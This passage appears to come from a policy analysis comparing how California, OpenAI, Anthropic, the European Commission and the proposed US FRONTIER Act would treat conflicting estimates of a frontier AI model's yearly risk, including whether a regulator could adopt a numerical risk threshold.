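None of these texts states what to do when two risk estimates conflict, and none sets a probability above which a regulator should restrict a model. In the worked case, California would leave the developer free to release the model, as would OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's options would do the same unless an evaluator found a significant risk. The Commission could restrict the model in Europe if its evaluation justified the higher estimate. The US Secretary could restrict it only by treating a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk as imminent.

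The FRONTIER Act leaves room for a numerical rule. If the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent risk, the bill requires a technical assessment using those methods before any final order. The methods could include a risk threshold and a procedure for dealing with a developer's lower estimate. The Secretary could therefore adopt a decision rule without another Act of Congress, but would have no duty to publish one.
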